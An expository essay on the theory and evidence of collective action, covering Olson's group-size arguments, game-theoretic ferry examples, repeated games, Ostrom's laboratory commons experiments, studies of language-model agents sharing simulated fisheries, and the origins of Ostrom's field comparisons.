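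Olson argued that the big American lobbies were by-products of organisations that people had other reasons to join. Labour unions grew once they bargained with employers, who could be made to hire only union members, and the unions gained political power later. The American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89 percent of doctors surveyed in Michigan received. University teachers had no lobby of comparable strength, and he thought the main reason was that separate learned societies ran their journals and conferences.

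The by-product theory also requires that the association have some advantage that a rival cannot easily copy. Otherwise, if the association adds the cost of lobbying to the price of its journal, a rival publisher can sell a similar journal for less. The medical societies had such an advantage because their members were willing to appear as expert witnesses for one another.

Business lobbies often didn't need to offer members anything besides lobbying, because many industries consist of a few large firms. Of 1,247 organisations in an official index of American lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business.

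### Testing the claim about size

The result of the refund example depends on the assumption that the group's total gain stays at 100 as membership rises from five to fifty, so that each owner's gain falls from 20 to 2. That is correct for a sum of money that members divide, but not for something like an uncrowded bridge, which is as useful to each person however many others cross it. If each of fifty people gained 20 from a bridge that cost 10, any one of them would gain by building it alone.

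Economists say such a good has jointness of supply, meaning it costs the same however many people enjoy it. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson's claim is clearly correct only when the cost rises at least in proportion to the number of people who share the good. The cost of much political action doesn't rise this way. For example, winning a tax loophole may take the same lobbying whether one company or a thousand can use it.

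When the cost is fixed, a larger group can even have an advantage, because it is more likely to include somebody unusually interested or wealthy. Oliver and Marwell imagined a computer centre that could join an international network if one user paid the fee, and only one user in a hundred was willing and able to pay it. A centre with 10 users has about a 10 percent chance of joining, a centre with 100 has about a 60 percent chance, and a centre with 1,000 is close to certain to join.

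A larger group may also need fewer contributors. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, users want to buy a $125 program and are willing to give $5 each on average. If they are all alike, it takes 25 of them. If a few are much more generous than the rest, the top 15 can cover the cost in a group of 100, and the top 7 can in a group of 10,000. Oliver and Marwell call these people the critical mass. They still have to find one another and coordinate, so the argument works best where likely contributors already know each other, as rich people and political activists often do. The argument fits a study of American campuses in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations.

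Olson had noticed the fixed-cost case. In a footnote he called it "empirically trivial" and added that the group would still get far too little of the good. Oliver and Marwell make the better case about how common such goods are, but Olson was right about the shortfall. Suppose each point of tax relief is worth 20 to every owner, however many owners there are, and the points again cost 10, 20, 30 and so on. An owner acting alone will buy the first point, but would only break even on a second and would lose money on a third, whatever the size of the group. Yet five owners together would do best with nine or ten points, and fifty owners with about a hundred.

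*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) found that large groups can have the advantage even when the winners must divide the prize. In its model, groups compete, and each group's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Whether the larger group has the advantage depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. The table applies the model's equations to a group of 10 and a group of 40 competing for the same sum of money.

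| Cost of one more hour of effort | Chance that the 10 win | Chance that the 40 win |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 80% | 20% |
| Rises in proportion to hours already given | 50% | 50% |
| Rises with the square of hours already given | 39% | 61% |

Each member of the larger group has less to gain and so gives less effort. But if long hours are much harder to give than short ones, forty people who give a little each can outdo ten who have to give a lot. Esteban and Ray proved that if the burden of an extra hour rises more than in proportion to the hours already given, the larger group is always more likely to win, even if the prize is purely private. They argue that this condition is realistic for groups that contribute time, since a day has only so many hours, but less realistic for rich groups that contribute money. Although the larger group wins more often, each of its members still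 has a lower expected payoff when the prize is purely private, because it is shared among more people.

A small change to the model brings Olson's result back. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) adds a small fixed burden of taking part, such as having to find out whom to pay. In a large group each person's best contribution is tiny, and if each member's use of the good reduces what is left for others by enough, the benefit of contributing is tiny too. The burden can then outweigh the benefit, in which case nobody contributes and the group gets nothing.

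Olson's view that larger groups are less likely to succeed also has support in cases where a fixed number of volunteers is enough. When the power fails, for example, only one household needs to telephone the electricity company. Oliver and Marwell thought that somebody nearly always calls, whether the affected group is large or small. Suppose that having the power restored is worth ten times the effort of calling. In an equilibrium where all households call with the same probability, each must believe there is a 10 percent chance that nobody else will call, since otherwise it would either always call or never call. With two households, the chance that neither calls is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. In a very large neighbourhood, each household hardly ever calls, and the chance that nobody does approaches 10 percent. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*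 (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) extended this result from one volunteer to any fixed number and found that larger groups have a lower chance of success. The example suggests, though, that the drop can be modest when volunteering takes little effort.

Group size affects real people less than these models predict. The experiments in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* used groups of up to 100 people, and large groups provided a public good even when a single contribution made almost no difference.

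After fifty years of such work, Olson's broader claim, that large groups get less of a shared good or none, holds only in some conditions. It is most likely to hold where members must divide the benefit, or where taking part at all takes money or effort. His more modest claim, that a larger group falls further short of what would be best for it, has held up much better, but it also has exceptions. A quarantine, for example, is only as good as its most careless participant, so nobody can free ride on the others' care, and a large group of similar members need not do worse than a small one.

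### Who pays for the rewards and punishments

Somebody has to supply the selective incentives, which raises the same difficulty as paying for a meter reader on the aquifer. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer objected in 1970 that Olson had therefore only moved the problem, since people who won't pay for a strike have no obvious reason to pay for punishing strikebreakers.

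Oliver (1980) replied in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* that a member can gain by supplying an incentive even when they would lose by contributing. Suppose each of fifty workers who joins a protest gives up 1 and adds 0.1 to the gain of every worker. A worker who joins loses 0.9 on balance, so nobody joins. But one worker who could persuade the other 49 to join by threatening to shun them would gain 4.9, and a threat that everyone believes takes almost no effort. If nobody believed it, the worker would have to shun 49 people or back down. The reply shows that enforcement can be rational for a single member, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

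Rewards and punishments also suit different tasks, because the cost of each depends on how many members cooperate. If either one costs $5 per person in a group of 100 and 10 members cooperate, rewarding them costs $50 and punishing the other 90 costs $450. If 95 cooperate, rewards cost $475 and punishments $25. Rewards are therefore cheaper for tasks that need only a few people, such as lobbying, and punishments are cheaper for tasks that need nearly everyone, such as strikes and vaccination campaigns.

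Enforcement that depends on punishment tends to come and go. Once nearly everyone complies, catching the last few offenders may not be worth the effort, so those in charge stop looking. More people then break the rule until enforcement is worthwhile again. People who have been punished may retaliate or leave, which hurts a movement that depends on having many members. Oliver thought a shared ideology could reduce both the need for punishment and the resentment it causes.

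People who supply incentives may need incentives themselves. Oliver's example is a charity drive that gives business leaders lunches and newspaper acknowledgements for pressing their employees to donate. Such a chain of incentives has to start with someone who finds it worthwhile to act without a further reward. That person may have a large stake in the outcome, as in a privileged group, or may be willing to give something up to see a rule kept, as many people in laboratory experiments are.

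## When competition has the structure of a commons problem

Competition for work or customers can have the same structure as overgrazing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* takes an example from John Stuart Mill, who supposed that all workers would gain if the working day fell from ten hours to nine. But each would do better by working the tenth hour while the others went home, so Mill thought they needed a law to get the shorter day.

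The political scientist Russell Hardin (not Garrett Hardin, who wrote "The Tragedy of the Commons") opened his book *Collective Action* (1982) with a chapter called *The Back of the Invisible Hand*. He argued that sellers' failure to fix prices is probably the most pervasive instance of Olson's logic, and that this failure is overwhelmingly beneficial.

A small change in how much each competitor gains by breaking ranks can create a different problem that needs a different remedy. Take two ferry companies, Red and Blue, that run the same crossing. Each can keep to a safe speed or race. The tables give their weekly profits in thousands of dollars.

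### Racing pays whatever the rival does

| | Blue keeps to a safe speed | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| **Red keeps to a safe speed** | Red 3, Blue 3 | Red 0, Blue 5 |
| **Red races** | Red 5, Blue 0 | Red 1, Blue 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the aquifer. By racing, Red gets 5 instead of 3 if Blue is slow, and 1 instead of 0 if Blue races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives Red the best result whatever Blue does, so a promise from Blue wouldn't change Red's best choice.

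A fine of more than 2 for racing would solve the problem. So would a binding vote, because neither company could then race while the other stayed slow. The choice would be between 3 each and 1 each, so both would vote for the safe speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that ordinary trade has the same structure. A buyer with $5,000 and a seller with a car would each prefer to have both the money and the car, but taking the other's property would usually be illegal, so they trade.

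Fines and binding votes need someone to enforce them. In *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, the political theorist Michael Taylor (1987) called such remedies external because they change people's options, attitudes or beliefs. He thought internal solutions, in which people cooperate without any such change, were more basic because external ones presuppose that somebody has already solved another problem. That problem is usually one of collective action, such as paying for the meter reader on the aquifer.

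### Each would hold back if the other did

Now suppose that passengers dislike a rough crossing, so a company that races alone earns only 2.

| | Blue keeps to a safe speed | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| **Red keeps to a safe speed** | Red 3, Blue 3 | Red 0, Blue 2 |
| **Red races** | Red 2, Blue 0 | Red 1, Blue 1 |

This is an assurance game. Red's best choice is to do whatever Blue does, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both are slow and one in which both race. If Red thinks Blue will be slow with probability p, it expects 3p from being slow and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Red does better by being slow when p is above a half. In *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics*, the economist Carlisle Ford Runge (1984) recalls an old example, Rousseau's stag hunt, which fails when one hunter leaves to shoot a hare.

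The companies can cooperate without fines if they have a reason to trust each other. A public promise might be enough, since neither would gain by breaking it, and a speed log that both could read would be better. Trust is harder to establish in a large group. Suppose ten companies face these payoffs and a single racer spoils the crossing for the rest. If a company is 90 percent sure that each of the others will go slow, the chance that all nine will is only 39 percent, so it races. It would need to be about 93 percent sure of each to go slow itself.

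In *Institutions and the Free Rider*, also from 1984, Runge argued that a prisoner's dilemma played once helps explain how institutions break down but not why people develop them. He thought an assurance game could help explain why, because in it people have a reason to set up an institution that coordinates what they expect of one another.

### Somebody has to give way

In the game of chicken, each side does worst when neither gives way. Suppose collisions use up all the profit when both companies race, but a company that goes slow against a racing rival still earns 1.

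| | Blue keeps to a safe speed | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| **Red keeps to a safe speed** | Red 3, Blue 3 | Red 1, Blue 5 |
| **Red races** | Red 5, Blue 1 | Red 0, Blue 0 |

Red now wants to race if Blue is slow and to be slow if Blue races. Each company wants the other to give way. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each races with probability two thirds. Both then race 44 percent of the time, and each earns about 1.7 on average.

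If Red and Blue take turns racing, one week each, both earn an average of 3, as much as if both were always slow, and neither can gain by breaking the arrangement in any week. Without such an arrangement, Red can gain by visibly committing to racing, for example by signing a contract that it can't meet at a safe speed, because Blue's best reply is then to slow down. But if both sign such contracts, they collide.

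Taylor pointed out that Olson's privileged groups can also face a game of chicken, when more than one member would be willing to provide the good alone. He argued that assurance games, and especially games of chicken, describe important kinds of public good better than the prisoner's dilemma does, and that some cooperation is more likely in these games even if people meet only once.

### A set number of contributors is enough

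Some goods exist only if enough people contribute. Suppose five ferry companies want a harbour radar that is worth 5 to each, and it will be built only if at least three of them pay 2 each. The table shows what one company gains.

| Other companies that pay | This company pays | This company does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | −2 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 0 |
| Three or four | 3 | 5 |

A company may refuse to pay because it fears that too few others will, or because it expects that enough others will. A refund if the plan fails removes the fear, since the −2 becomes 0, but it leaves the temptation to let others pay. The companies can deal with that temptation by naming the three that must contribute, perhaps by lot. Each of the three then knows that there will be no radar without its money. The companies could also require all five to pay, but then any one of them could hold out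 for a bribe, as Olson warned.

If fifty companies could use the same radar and three were enough to pay for it, those three would find it hard to discipline the rest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, they couldn't punish free riders by withdrawing their own contributions without harming themselves.

### Which game the fishery resembles

The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote that it would be hard to find another passage of similar length and fame with as many errors as Garrett Hardin's on the pasture. Adding cattle has costs for the herdsman too, and without knowing them nobody can say whether an open pasture will ruin everyone, some people or no one. Runge built on this criticism, using a model from Dasgupta in which users of a commons have no dominant strategy, because the best amount for each to take depends on what the others take. He concluded that the problem is one of expectations.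 If users could be sure that the others would hold back, he argued, there would be no reason to suppose that they would take too much.

In the fishery with eight users, a user's best number of days at sea is 36 minus half the total days that the other seven fish. If they fish 56 days in total, his best reply is 8, so Runge is right that no single choice is always best. But the argument goes wrong where being sure of the others makes cheating more attractive. If all eight agree to fish 4.5 days each, and one user is certain that the others will, his best reply is about 20 days, which would earn him more than 100 instead of 40.5.

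The same is true in Runge's model, because when use is at the level best for the group, a user who takes a little more still gains more than his share of the damage. Such a commons is closer to chicken than to an assurance game, since a user gains less from taking more when others take a lot. An agreement to limit fishing therefore needs enforcement as well as trust. Runge counted enforcement among the tasks of institutions, but his claim that overuse is "entirely avoidable" depends on enforcement more than he acknowledged.

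### When repetition sustains restraint

Competitors usually meet more than once, so they can base their choices on what their rivals did before. Taylor looked for an internal solution in this repetition. He assumed the worst case, a prisoner's dilemma in every round, and showed that cooperation can still be rational for people who care only about their own payoffs.

Let T be the payoff for cheating on a rival who holds back, R the payoff when both hold back and P the payoff when both cheat. Let d be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a dollar next week is worth d dollars now. Each company holds back until the other cheats, and from then on it cheats in every round. A company that always holds back receives

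R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A company that cheats receives T once and P ever after:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which means

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The first ferry table has T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, a company that holds back receives 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. A company that cheats receives 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which also adds up to 6.

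This assumes that Blue sees the cheating after one round and responds in the next. If the cheating stays hidden for k rounds, Red collects T in all of them before its payoff drops to P, and the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

| Rounds before the rival finds out | Lowest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The weight d also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. A company that discounts next week's money by 5 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of the contest ending has a d of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. That is high enough to sustain restraint if its rival would discover cheating within two rounds, but not if discovery would take three. Better monitoring can therefore make restraint possible between rivals who would otherwise be too impatient for it.

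Even when d is high enough, repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. Two companies that each expect the other to race will keep racing, because neither gains by slowing down alone. Taylor thought the most serious effect of group size was that this kind of conditional cooperation is harder in larger groups. Each company has more rivals to watch, and returning to racing to punish one cheat also hurts every company that held back.

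After the Second World War, seventeen whaling countries set up the International Whaling Commission, which had no powers of enforcement. They met year after year but often could not agree on the quotas that biologists recommended, and some broke the limits they did agree on. During the 1950s and 1960s whalers nearly wiped out the blue and fin-back whales, although they knew they were killing more than the stocks could replace. By 1968 only Japan and the Soviet Union were still in the industry.

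Taylor cites the mathematician Colin Clark, who showed that even a sole owner with no rivals may rationally hunt a species to extinction if he discounts the future heavily enough. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to him now, and prices and hunting costs stay the same, leaving whales in the sea pays only if the stock grows by more than about 11 percent a year. Stocks of large whales grow more slowly than that. The extinction wouldn't be a tragedy of the commons, because the owner gets the outcome he prefers.

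The argument from repetition fails when a single round decides everything. Suppose the harbour authority will give the whole route for twenty years to whichever company carries the most passengers this summer. If Red wins by racing, Blue has no ferries left on the crossing and can't retaliate. A large prize also raises the temptation. If T were 50 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.96 even if the two companies kept competing. A penalty would have to come before the award. The authority could, for instance, disqualify any company it caught racing. Alternatively, the companies could agree in advance to share the route, if something bound the winner to the agreement.

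### Selection without choice

The discussion so far has assumed that companies choose whether to race. But competition can also reduce restraint across the industry without any company changing its mind, if companies that hold back grow more slowly than those that don't.

Garrett Hardin argued that if a society appeals to people's consciences to have fewer children, those who ignore the appeal will have more of the next generation's children. If children tend to take after their parents, whether through genes or upbringing, the willingness to respond becomes rarer. Hardin took the argument from Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, who thought the change might take hundreds of generations. Hardin added that the same thing happens whenever society asks people who exploit a commons to restrain themselves for the general good.

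With firms it could happen faster. Suppose restrained firms and careless firms each start with half of a market, and the restrained ones grow by 5 percent a period while the careless ones grow by 10 percent. After 20 periods the restrained firms are 1.05²⁰ = 2.65 times their original size, and the careless ones are 1.10²⁰ = 6.73 times theirs. The restrained share is

2.65/(2.65 + 6.73) = 28 percent

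After 50 periods, the restrained firms' market share is 9 percent. No firm has become less careful, and the restrained firms have grown throughout, but careless firms now hold most of the market.

The calculation assumes that the gap in growth lasts, that firms keep their policies as they grow and that carelessness never harms the careless firms themselves. A rule that binds every firm removes the gap, and the share stays at 50 percent. Buyers who reward restraint can also close the gap if their extra custom adds 5 points to the restrained firms' growth. So can accidents, if they shut down one in 22 careless firms each period and so reduce that group's growth from 10 to 5 percent. Hardin's argument is therefore sound where restraint slows growth and people or firms pass on their practices mainly to their own successors. It is weaker where they copy others, because a practice can then spread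 even if those who began it grow slowly.

Hardin also objected that people who hear an appeal to conscience receive two messages: the intended one, that they are irresponsible if they refuse, and an unintended one, that they are simpletons if they comply, because they stand aside while everyone else exploits the commons. This objection fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone earns 0. It fits the assurance game less well, because a company that expects the others to comply does best by complying too. In that game, an appeal that reaches everyone at once might work.

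### Rivals who want to be ahead

Hardin and Olson assumed that members of a group have a common interest, even if they fail to act on it. Rivals who care only about their relative position may have no common interest. Taylor reads the philosopher Thomas Hobbes as assuming that people value both their own payoff and "eminence", the difference between their payoff and other people's.

If the ferry companies cared only about this difference, they would be level at 0 whether both went slowly or both raced, and a company that raced alone would be 5 ahead. Both would therefore race. Since they would consider all ties equally good, even one in which a collision sank both fleets, neither would regret racing or have a reason to vote for a speed limit.

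Repetition would not help them either. In the condition for restraint, T is now 5 while R and P are both 0, so d would have to be 1, which means each company would have to care as much about the distant future as about today. Less extreme rivalry leaves some room for agreement. If each company valued a dollar of lead as much as a dollar of profit, T would be 10, R would be 3 and P would be 1, and d would have to be at least 0.78 instead of 0.5.

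The arms race that opens Hardin's essay involved both rivalry and a common interest. Each side wanted to be stronger than the other, but each also wanted to be safe, and both could become safer at the same time. If each had wanted only to be stronger, neither would have had a reason to stop.

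## What people do in laboratory commons

In the standard theory, talking makes no difference in a commons unless someone can enforce what people agree to. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by paying people to play the fishery game with eight users. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's line that covenants without the sword are but words.

Each of the eight players received 10 or 25 tokens in every round. Players could spend each token on the shared resource or on other work, as a fisher might spend a day. Choices were anonymous. Players kept what they earned, between $15 and $25 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

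The theory predicts that each player will put in 8 tokens, whether they have 10 or 25, and that the group will earn 39 percent of the attainable surplus. Ostrom reports that groups that could not talk earned less than this, 34 percent when each player had 10 tokens and 21 percent when each had 25. A little more overuse is enough to produce the larger gap, since a group that put in 68 tokens every round instead of the predicted 64 would earn 21 percent.

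The theory therefore correctly predicted overuse, but not how individuals choose. In many sessions no player followed the equilibrium strategy, even when the group's average came close to it. The number of tokens also affected how much people put in, although in theory it should not have.

### Adding talk and fines

Some groups could then talk face to face, either once or before every round. Others could talk only if their members voluntarily raised a set sum to pay for the discussion. The experimenters did not enforce any agreement, and after each discussion the players again chose separately and anonymously.

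In another set of sessions, after ten ordinary rounds, any player could pay a fee to fine another. The screen showed how much each player had put in, identifying players only by number. Some groups could not talk at all, some had one discussion, and some met and voted on whether to have fines.

| Tokens each | Rules | Share of attainable surplus | Share left after fees and fines | Choices that broke the agreement |
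|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No talk | 34% | – | – |
| 10 | Talk that players pay for | about 80% | – | – |
| 10 | Talk before every round | 99% | – | – |
| 25 | No talk | 21% | – | – |
| 25 | One discussion | 55% | – | 25% |
| 25 | Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| 25 | Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| 25 | One discussion, imposed fines | 85% | 67% | – |
| 25 | Discussion, then a vote for fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

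A single conversation more than doubled the earnings of groups with 25 tokens, even though nobody could enforce the promises made in it. The results with paid discussions are also hard to reconcile with the standard theory. A discussion is a public good for the group, so each player could have waited for the others to pay for it, yet these groups still reached about 80 percent.

Agreements were weaker when players had more tokens, because each had more to gain by cheating. If all eight agree to put in 4.5 tokens each, a player with 25 tokens can cheat by putting in 20, which earns about 103 instead of 40.5 and leaves the other seven with 23 each. A player with 10 tokens can put in at most 10, which earns about 76 and leaves the others with 34 each. Ostrom compared the two situations to farmers cutting trees with chainsaws and farmers with only handsaws.

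Groups whose members could fine one another but not talk ended up worse off than groups without fines. Players fined one another more than the theory predicts. They mostly fined those who had invested heavily in the shared resource, and did so more often when the fee for imposing a fine was low. They punished so much that the cost outweighed the benefit, although Olson's critics had asked why anyone would pay to punish free riders. Ostrom suggested that players got some personal satisfaction from punishing.

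The experimenters subtracted fines from the players' earnings, so the net figures count every fine as a loss. A village that put its fines into a common fund would lose only what it spent on catching and punishing people, so the 9 percent probably makes fines look worse than they would be in such a village.

The groups that voted for fines did best and hardly needed to use them, since fees and fines cost them only 3 percentage points. But groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative from the start, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the vote.

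### Why talking helps

Players who could talk usually first worked out which total would earn the group the most and how to divide it. They then promised to keep to their shares, and began to trust one another when they saw that most had done so. If the total came out too high, they could use the next discussion to scold whoever had cheated, without knowing who it was.

In an experiment that Ostrom attributes to Moir (1995), players learned which joint plan would earn the group the most but had no chance to make promises. They changed what they took in the next round, then went back to their old habits. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found much the same in 1985 in a game about paying for a public good. Ignorance of the best plan was therefore not the main obstacle.

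Later experiments with limited information support this reading. Janssen found that restricting communication hurt groups more than restricting information. Not everyone has to take part in the discussion, either. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) ran a public goods game in which only some members of each group could talk. People who already cared about others cooperated more even if they were left out, while more selfish people cooperated if they had taken part.

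### Do fines add anything once people can talk?

In the original experiments, fines seemed to help groups that had talked once, since their earnings rose from 55 percent to 67 percent even after costs. Most later work has not found this benefit.

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and two other researchers used a more lifelike game. Thirty-three groups of five moved figures around a computer screen to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew near existing ones, so a group that harvested too fast destroyed its supply. The screen started with 210 tokens, and a patient group could collect about 665 in four minutes.

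Groups that could neither talk nor punish cleared the screen of tokens in about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in the second and third periods. Groups that could send text messages before each period often agreed to leave the tokens alone for a while so that more would grow. Talking raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens from a baseline of about 298. When players could instead punish by paying one token to take two from another player, the harvest did not improve significantly. Allowing both talking and punishment brought no significant gain over talking alone.

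This is probably because a fine without an explanation is hard to interpret. A player who lost two tokens could not tell whether the offence was going too fast, taking too much or harvesting in the wrong place. Players who could talk slowed down after being fined, but those who could not talk behaved no differently from anyone else. Fines also damaged agreements. Groups that had only talked kept up their good harvests after the researchers switched off the messages, while groups that had talked and fined one another did not. Some players retaliated, and those who could not talk said they often avoided punishing others for fear of retaliation.

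Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found a similar result in a different game. Fines raised neither cooperation nor the group's yield, whether or not players could talk, and they concluded that players who can talk do not need to punish one another. They noted that earlier evidence in favour of fines came from games with linear payoffs, where each contribution is worth the same however much others have given, so it is obvious what a good player should do. In a fishery, the best amount to catch depends on how much everyone else catches, so a fine is harder to interpret.

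Larger reviews also find that talk raises cooperation, but they find more benefit from punishment. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that talk raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talks cooperates more than about 84 percent of people in groups that do not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, and written messages by only 0.46. *Institutions and cooperation*, which covers six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with more than 229,000 participants, found that talk and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature it examined.

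Researchers disagree about fines partly because they measured different things. A fine can make people cooperate more and still leave the group poorer, as happened in the original experiments when players could not talk. Balliet and Van Lange compared 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people generally trusted one another, which suggests that it is a poor substitute for trust.

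Retaliation weakens fines too. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) let players punish those who had punished them and found that sanctions had only modest effects, whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions. But groups may be able to learn to punish better. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) found that inexperienced groups built wiser enforcement systems when given guidance based on restorative justice.

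On balance, the case for talk is much stronger than the case for fines. Fines look most useful when a group has discussed their purpose and chosen them itself, but there is less evidence for this.

### How far the results reach

Ostrom summarized her experiments cautiously. Her players were in small groups with equal resources, and they knew exactly how their choices affected their earnings. A real fishing village has rich and poor households, and its members may disagree about whether the fish are disappearing. The players also had little at stake and could not lose their livelihoods.

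Monitoring was also far easier than it usually is outside the laboratory. When players could impose fines, the computer showed them what everyone had put in, at no charge. On a real irrigation canal, someone has to walk along it and check for theft. Ostrom and the game theorist Franz Weissing modelled irrigation monitoring and found that it can limit theft only if the reward for catching a thief makes up for the effort of looking.

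It is unclear how well the results carry over to large groups. Balliet found that talk helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones, and *Institutions and cooperation* found no consistent effect of group size. Both findings count against a simple version of Olson's argument, but laboratory groups are far smaller than the latent groups he had in mind, and a million people cannot all talk face to face. The experiments support Hardin in the sessions without talk, which Ostrom thought roughly resembled large, unorganised groups using an international commons.

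Researchers have nevertheless used such games to study problems as large as climate change. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026) reviewed 165 sources and found that games had helped researchers understand cooperation by simplifying the trade-off between individual and shared interests. That simplicity also makes it risky to apply a percentage from eight players in a laboratory to governments negotiating a treaty.

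### When language models share a fishery

Since 2024 researchers have also given these games to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses what to do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

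The agents can catch 10 tons each every month, because the remaining 50 tons will grow back to 100. If they each catch even one ton more, the lake starts the second, third and fourth months with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and they take the last fish in the fourth. Catching 10 tons a month would bring each agent 120 tons over a year, while splitting the whole lake in the first month would bring each only 20.

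Piatti and colleagues also tested a shared pasture and a polluted river with the same underlying arithmetic. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison failed every time, and several of those never got past the first month. These models are now well out of date, so the survival rates matter less than what made the agents succeed or fail.

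The agents seem to have failed for a different reason from Moir's players. When Piatti and colleagues reminded the agents how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink, the resource lasted about four months longer on average. Moir's players had received similar information and soon ignored it. The human players already understood the problem but were tempted to cheat, while many of the models apparently had not worked out what their catches would do to the resource. Even the best models, when asked to choose a catch on their own, picked a sustainable amount no more than 30 percent of the time.

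Discussion helped the agents, as it had helped people. Removing it increased overuse by 22 percent in the four most successful models. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that better reasoning does not solve the problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how much to contribute to a public good. Models designed to reason at length before answering often became free riders. This need not conflict with GovSim, where even a selfish agent has a reason to keep the fish alive for next month. In a public goods game, an agent that reasons carefully about its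 own payoff may conclude that it should contribute nothing.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested leading models in a repeated public goods game with punishment. Without communication, the models did not cooperate at all. Across the study's conditions, cooperation commonly collapsed in the last round. One agent explained that contributing no longer made sense because nobody could reward or punish it afterwards. This is the standard argument about repeated games, but people in experiments follow it much less strictly.

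Punishment has been even less reliable among agents than among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents often punished those who had contributed the most, which defeats the purpose of punishment. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors instead, but there was too little evidence to show that size was the reason. The agents hardly ever retaliated, so they avoided one of the problems people have with fines.

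Language model agents are poor stand-ins for human players. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human results. People cooperate in roughly 20 to 50 percent of choices in prisoner's dilemmas, but every model either cooperated far more than that or not at all. In public goods games, people usually contribute less as the rounds go on, and only one model did the same. Some agents may not be responding to the incentives at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when it returned nothing. Such an agent's generosity in an experiment might be a poor guide to what it would do when the stakes changed.

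Most of these simulations also give every agent the same power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all the agents in GovSim have equal rights to the fish, whereas in many real disputes one party can take whatever the others leave.

The closest counterpart to Ostrom's voting groups is a version of GovSim in which agents propose rules and vote on them, and the software enforces those that pass. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found that, when fish were plentiful, self-governance raised the share of runs in which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. Unlike human villagers, the agents did not have to pay anyone to enforce the rules. Self-governance brought no such benefit when the lake could not feed all five agents, because no rule about sharing the catch could then keep everyone alive.

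## How lasting self-governed commons work

Unlike players in a laboratory, villagers who share a pasture have to keep track of who uses it themselves, and their rules have to outlast the people who first agreed to them. To find out how some villages have managed this, Ostrom compared systems that users had run for a century or more with others that had failed (*Governing the Commons*, 1990).

### Collecting the cases

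For her doctorate in the early 1960s, Ostrom studied water producers near Los Angeles who organised to keep seawater out of their groundwater. In 1981 a colleague, Paul Sabatier, asked how she knew that the arrangements were still working 15 years later, and she had no good answer. Her student William Blomquist investigated and found that the producers' institutions were still running and the groundwater was in much better condition, but a few basins in one state could not support a general theory.

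Ostrom found more material when she joined the National Research Council's panel on common property in 1985. The panel had asked field researchers to describe their cases under the same headings: the physical resource, the rules for entry and use, how people behaved, and the results. Hundreds of similar accounts already existed, scattered across disciplines. Fenton Martin, who compiled a bibliography at Indiana University, soon had nearly 1,000 cases, and by about 1989 she had nearly 5,000.

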